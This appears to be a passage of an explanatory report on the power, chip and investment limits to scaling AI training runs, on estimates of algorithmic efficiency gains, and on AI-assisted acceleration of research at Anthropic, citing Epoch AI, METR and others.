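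Better connections between chips would also raise the threshold of 2 × 10^28. The simulated machines linked chips at full speed in groups of eight. Nvidia's newer racks link 72, so the threshold is probably already too low. With full-speed links between all chips and a tenth of the delay, it would rise to 5 × 10^31. Networks with fewer, wider layers would also need fewer sequential steps, though they might lose some of the benefits of depth.

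### Power

In 2024, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, which would bring the largest run to 2 × 10^29 FLOP. It separately estimated the largest run that each resource would allow by then.

| Resource | Largest possible run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
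| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delay | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The training run for Llama 3.1 needed 27 megawatts, or 1,700 watts per chip including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the remaining energy use, and runs to last three times as long. With those changes, the larger run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts. All the data centres in the United States used about 20 gigawatts in 2024.

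Construction has gone faster than the low end of this forecast. The site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 in Memphis is now the largest known data centre, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At the speed per H100 reached in training Llama 3, it could perform 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP in three months, or 1.4 × 10^28 in nine. It is already in the range Epoch AI gave for a single site in 2030.

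OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company expects to pass 10 in 2027. Epoch AI's best guess in 2024 was that the best-supplied company could use 8 gigawatts for one training run by 2030. OpenAI could have that much capacity three years earlier if it meets its target, though it will need a large part to serve users.

A developer can also draw on several power grids by dividing a run between distant sites. Exchanging one round of corrections over an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre takes about 0.11 seconds, which allows 240 million rounds in 300 days. Epoch AI calculated that, with batches of 60 million tokens, this would allow a run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP, so distance limits training much less than the power supply does.

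The grid is slow to expand. In the United States, a new transmission line typically takes ten years, and the average wait to connect a new power plant had reached five. Developers can build gas or solar plants on their own sites in under two years, and Epoch AI expected that by 2030 power would cost about 40% as much as the chips it runs. A company that plans three to five years ahead can therefore avoid much of the problem by paying for its own power plants. But later estimates of the power needed are higher. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch AI's projection from April 2025 that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion.

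### Chips

A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would occupy about 20 million H100-equivalents for most of a year. One company would need to control as much computing power as chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

In 2024 Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips produced to grow by 30% to 100% a year and chips to become 44% faster each year, which together would multiply new capacity by 1.9 to 2.9 each year. The actual figure is 2.5, in the upper part of that range. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped chips made for Google with the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

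Some of this growth drew on existing capacity. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could quickly switch to making AI chips. They can switch only once, so making more AI chips after that requires new factories and more of the special memory and packaging that were already the bottlenecks in 2024. There were signs of shortage by May 2026, when the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year.

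Leading developers can still increase their computing faster than chip production grows for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used roughly 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their computing every year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% in about five. After that, their computing can grow hardly any faster than the world's total.

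### Money

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion during 2026, about three times as much as the year before. These totals cover both training models and serving users, who bring in revenue.

Investment in data centres is larger still. R&D World's *AI’s Spinal Tap moment* reported in early 2026 that the four biggest American technology companies would spend $635 billion to $665 billion on capital that year, and that Morgan Stanley expected large cloud companies to borrow $400 billion to help pay for it. By October, the four companies' plans added up to as much as $740 billion, as reported in Fortune.

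Epoch AI put total AI capital spending in May at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading developers have taken most of the available chips, this spending would have to more than double every year for their computing to keep growing fourfold a year, even with better chips. Even just doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

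That condition could conceivably be met, because workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, and a system that could do even a tenth of their work might justify several trillion dollars of investment. But investors would have to commit the money before they knew whether the system worked. Goldman Sachs' chief economist said in February 2026 that AI investment had added "basically zero" to American economic growth in 2025.

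### Which limit comes first

In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that power would run short first, followed by chips, but estimated that these limits would still allow a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. That is about 200 times GPT-6 Astra's reported compute. By the Chinchilla exponents, that increase would remove about 56% of the reducible loss, not counting improvements in methods. The largest runs have kept to the forecast so far. Fourfold annual growth from the largest run of 2024 would have reached 8 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026, slightly less than GPT-6 Astra's reported compute.

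Events since then suggest that limits on investment will slow progress before a lack of power stops it. Companies have built large sites faster than the cautious forecasts predicted, but they have done so by increasing investment at a rate that cannot last long. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible causes of a slowdown, along with tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly from some point between 2027 and 2029.

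Training compute now grows fivefold a year, so a 200-fold increase takes a little over three years. It would take almost six years if the largest runs grew only as fast as new chip capacity does now, and about 13 if budgets stayed constant and chips improved by a factor of 1.49 a year.

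## How fast the same ability becomes cheaper to train

Those waiting times are based only on the number of operations, and developers keep learning to get more out of each one. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the number of operations needed to train an image classifier to AlexNet's level fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Because they measured operations rather than dollars, the drop does not include any gains from better chips.

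Researchers call this a gain in algorithmic efficiency, meaning that the same amount of training compute produces more ability. They measure it by fixing a level of performance and tracking the compute needed to reach it. If last year's methods took 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain score and this year's take 2 × 10^24, efficiency has risen fivefold. The term is a little misleading, since the gain can come from better training data as well as better algorithms.

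### Estimates of the yearly saving

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They adapted the Chinchilla formula so that each passing year works like an increase in parameters and data:

L = A/(N × e^(aY))^α + B/(D × e^(bY))^β

Y is the number of years since a starting date, and a and b are the rates at which methods improve. A later model therefore behaves like an older one with more parameters, trained on more text. According to the fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is a factor of about 2.8 a year. Growth in compute still contributed more to progress over the period than better methods did.

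The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, which is clearly false. It also measures only text prediction, so it leaves out reasoning models.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) held ability constant instead of loss. They used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale. The method predicts a score of 50% when ability equals difficulty, and the predicted score rises along an S-shaped curve as ability exceeds difficulty. If benchmarks share some models, the method can therefore compare old and new models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

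To separate compute from methods, they looked at three families of Llama models. Models within a family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute, and on average ability rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among leading models, ability at constant compute rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving is therefore

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on the 0.168, which comes from only 12 models. Across the three families, the estimates range from no saving to a factor of 50. A second approach, which follows the models with the best methods instead of those with the highest ability, gives a factor of 9.

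Anson Ho reviewed the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess, counting all stages of training, is that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. Ho calls the evidence shoddy but notes that quite different methods all suggest the compute needed falls severalfold each year.

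### What DeepSeek-V3 saved, and how

DeepSeek-V3 drew wide attention to these savings. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that training the model had taken 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.6 million at $2 an hour. V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1, used less than a tenth of the training compute, and beat it on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

Much of the reduction in training compute came from activating only part of the network for each token. In most layers, DeepSeek replaced the ordinary block of neurons with 257 smaller blocks, called experts. One expert processes every token. A small router scores the other 256 on how well they suit the token and sends the token to the best eight. Each token uses 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. Using all of them would have taken 18 times as much compute but also produced a better model, so the efficiency gain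 is much smaller than 18-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate from earlier research that the gain is about twofold for the same performance.

DeepSeek also did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers take half the memory, and the chips can multiply them about twice as fast. But they are rounded more coarsely. The format has only eight values between 1 and 2, so 1.1 becomes 1.125. To limit the error, DeepSeek gave small groups of numbers their own scaling factors and added the products at higher precision. In its test runs, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers. Lower precision makes each operation cheaper but doesn't reduce the number of operations, so estimates of algorithmic efficiency in FLOP don't include this saving.

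Choosing better text can save more compute than redesigning the network, at least for small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained networks with every combination of seven public model recipes and seven public text collections, dating from 2019 to 2025. The 2019 collection held web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The makers of the 2025 collection started from scrapes of the whole web and trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. At 10^19 FLOP, switching to the newer text helped as much as training with 12 times the compute, while switching to the newer recipe helped as much as training with 3.7 times the compute.

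Patel and Han consider the two gains mostly independent. But their combined figure of 1.57 times a year amounts to about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the two gains would give 44-fold. They also suspect that filtering matters less for large networks, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text and need far more of it.

Distillation trains a small student network on the output of a large teacher. Ordinary text gives only one right token at each position, which might be "cat" after "She fed the". A teacher can supply a probability for every token, perhaps 50% for "cat", 30% for "dog" and 10% for "baby", so the student learns about several continuations from one sentence. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

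That 3% leaves out the teacher's training. Distillation makes it cheap to approach an existing model's ability, but it doesn't make the first model with that ability any cheaper to train. A follower can save a huge amount. In *What I learned this week*, Patel calculates that a trillion tokens from Claude Opus 4.6 would cost $25 million at list price, though a trillion is only a guess at how many tokens a copier would need.

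DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 is similarly incomplete. V3's last training stage used reasoning written by an R1-type model, and the figure doesn't include the cost of training that model. DeepSeek said it also excludes earlier research and experiments. If final runs made up 9.6% to 22.6% of DeepSeek's research computing, the range that Denain and Wu found, the total computing cost was about $25 million to $58 million, before salaries. The $5.6 million is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the run once the method has been worked out, but it is far too low for the cost of developing V3.

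### Savings that grow with the size of the run

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the roughly 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Removing most of them less than doubled the compute. Together, the improvements and the switch from the LSTM, the recurrent network that transformers replaced, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains. Adding generous estimates for better data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts models still left the total gain under 100-fold.

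They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. This happens when one design's loss falls more steeply with compute than the other's. If the new design's scaling exponent is 1.25 times the old one's, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed grows with the fourth root of compute, so that factor is ten times larger for a run 10,000 times larger.

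When Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the largest training runs of 2023, they found a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. Replacing the LSTM with the transformer contributed a factor of 352, Chinchilla's better balance of parameters and text a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. Counted in doublings, the first two changes made up 88% of the gain. For a developer with 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be as little as 20-fold, which is less than the improvement in chips over a decade.

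| Estimate | What stays fixed | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Score on fairly easy questions, small models | 1.57 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction, extended to 2023's largest runs | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction | 2.8 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Ability across many benchmarks | 6 times |
| Epoch AI | Ability, counting all stages of training | 10 times |

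The estimates differ partly because of what they include. The two lowest estimates leave out reinforcement learning and text written by other models, and Patel and Han's networks were too small to benefit from changes that help only at larger scales.

Because efficiency gains depend on scale, measured progress also depends on which model is the baseline. In a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but no new ideas, efficiency appears to rise 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. The apparent yearly gain comes from scaling, so gains of this kind can't replace it.

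The difference matters if budgets stay constant and only chips improve, in which case a 200-fold increase in compute takes about 13 years. If better methods also reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, developers could get the equivalent of that increase in three and a half years. If stopping the growth of compute lowered that saving to a factor of 1.57 a year, they would need more than six years.

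The evidence for scale-dependence is suggestive but limited. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the researchers extrapolated the LSTM curve to runs about five orders of magnitude larger than those they tested. A small error in the curve's slope would therefore change the 352 figure a lot. The experiments also include no methods from after 2023. Ho points out that abilities have since improved with little growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

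Small developers therefore gain less from new designs but much from distillation, as long as someone else keeps training large models. If the cost of training the same ability fell tenfold each year, a follower could match a $1.4 billion run for $14 million two years later. By then the leader would probably have spent its own savings on a better model.

### Anthropic in 2026

The leaders' own models also show large savings. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed in the post comparing loss with ability that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Training with 10^26 FLOP takes less than five times the compute estimated for GPT-4 and costs about $140 million at the Llama 3 speed and $2 per chip-hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick in a statement quoted by the programmer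 Simon Willison.

Kaplan said "most", so the largest Claude models may be exceptions. If a larger model wrote some of the training data for the smaller ones, the smaller models' totals also understate the computing used to produce them. Still, the disclosure is hard to reconcile with the view that every advance needs a much larger training run.

METR spent 11 weeks examining how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, with access to internal scores, compute figures and about 15 staff interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's main conclusions from November 2026. Scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that, on tasks with clear specifications, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between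 March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the acceleration. Its guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

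Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could show others how to go faster. METR warns that the index favours tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It gave very little weight to polls of staff who put their own speed-up as high as 12 times. The doubling is well supported for benchmark scores, but the estimate of how much of it is due to AI is closer to an informed opinion.

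### Whether AI-led research could remove the cost limit

AI is already very good at some of this research. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the same code for training a small network. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speed-up of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up. However, people set the goal and the test in advance, and Anthropic finds that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals.

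Faster coding speeds up a whole project by a much smaller factor. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that in spring 2026, research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic had sped up by about 1.6 times, but overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times. Suppose a project spends 40% of its time on coding and 60% waiting for experiments. Coding ten times as fast would make the project 1.56 times as fast, and even instant coding would make it only 1.67 times as fast.

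The wait for experimental results can also shrink. Code that trains a small network 52 times as fast allows many more experiments on the same chips, and a better researcher wastes fewer of them. But small experiments can be misleading. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Because some ideas help more at large scale, a valuable one can also look unimpressive until somebody pays for a large test. Large tests would add to research spending, which already far exceeds the cost of final training runs.

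Economists' models of runaway acceleration depend on the returns to research. If doubling all the research ever done multiplies efficiency by 2^r, progress accelerates when r is greater than 1. With r = 1.2, a doubling of research makes AI researchers 2.3 times as productive, so the next doubling comes sooner, while with r = 0.5 it makes them only 1.4 times as productive and the acceleration fades. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Ho notes that estimates of faster efficiency growth raise r, while scale-dependence lowers it because part of the gain came from larger training runs rather than research. Ho expects computing power to be a strong constraint but still sees a 15% chance of something like a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year.

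Research on data may be easier to automate. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, notes that an automated researcher could test many ways of selecting text by training a model on each selection. Data can also run short, but Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage would slow such an acceleration but not stop it.

In OpenAI's essay on loss, Pachocki writes that a rapid series of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, similar to the sudden run of groundbreaking results in mathematics. He concedes that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. This weakens the comparison considerably, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, while the only sure test of a training method for very large networks is to train one. He also attributes only a smaller part of the faster fall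 in OpenAI's loss in 2026 to automation.

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or ideas would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though it was not confident of this. But Anthropic's computing power was growing rapidly, and nobody has yet observed whether AI can speed up research as much when it stops growing.
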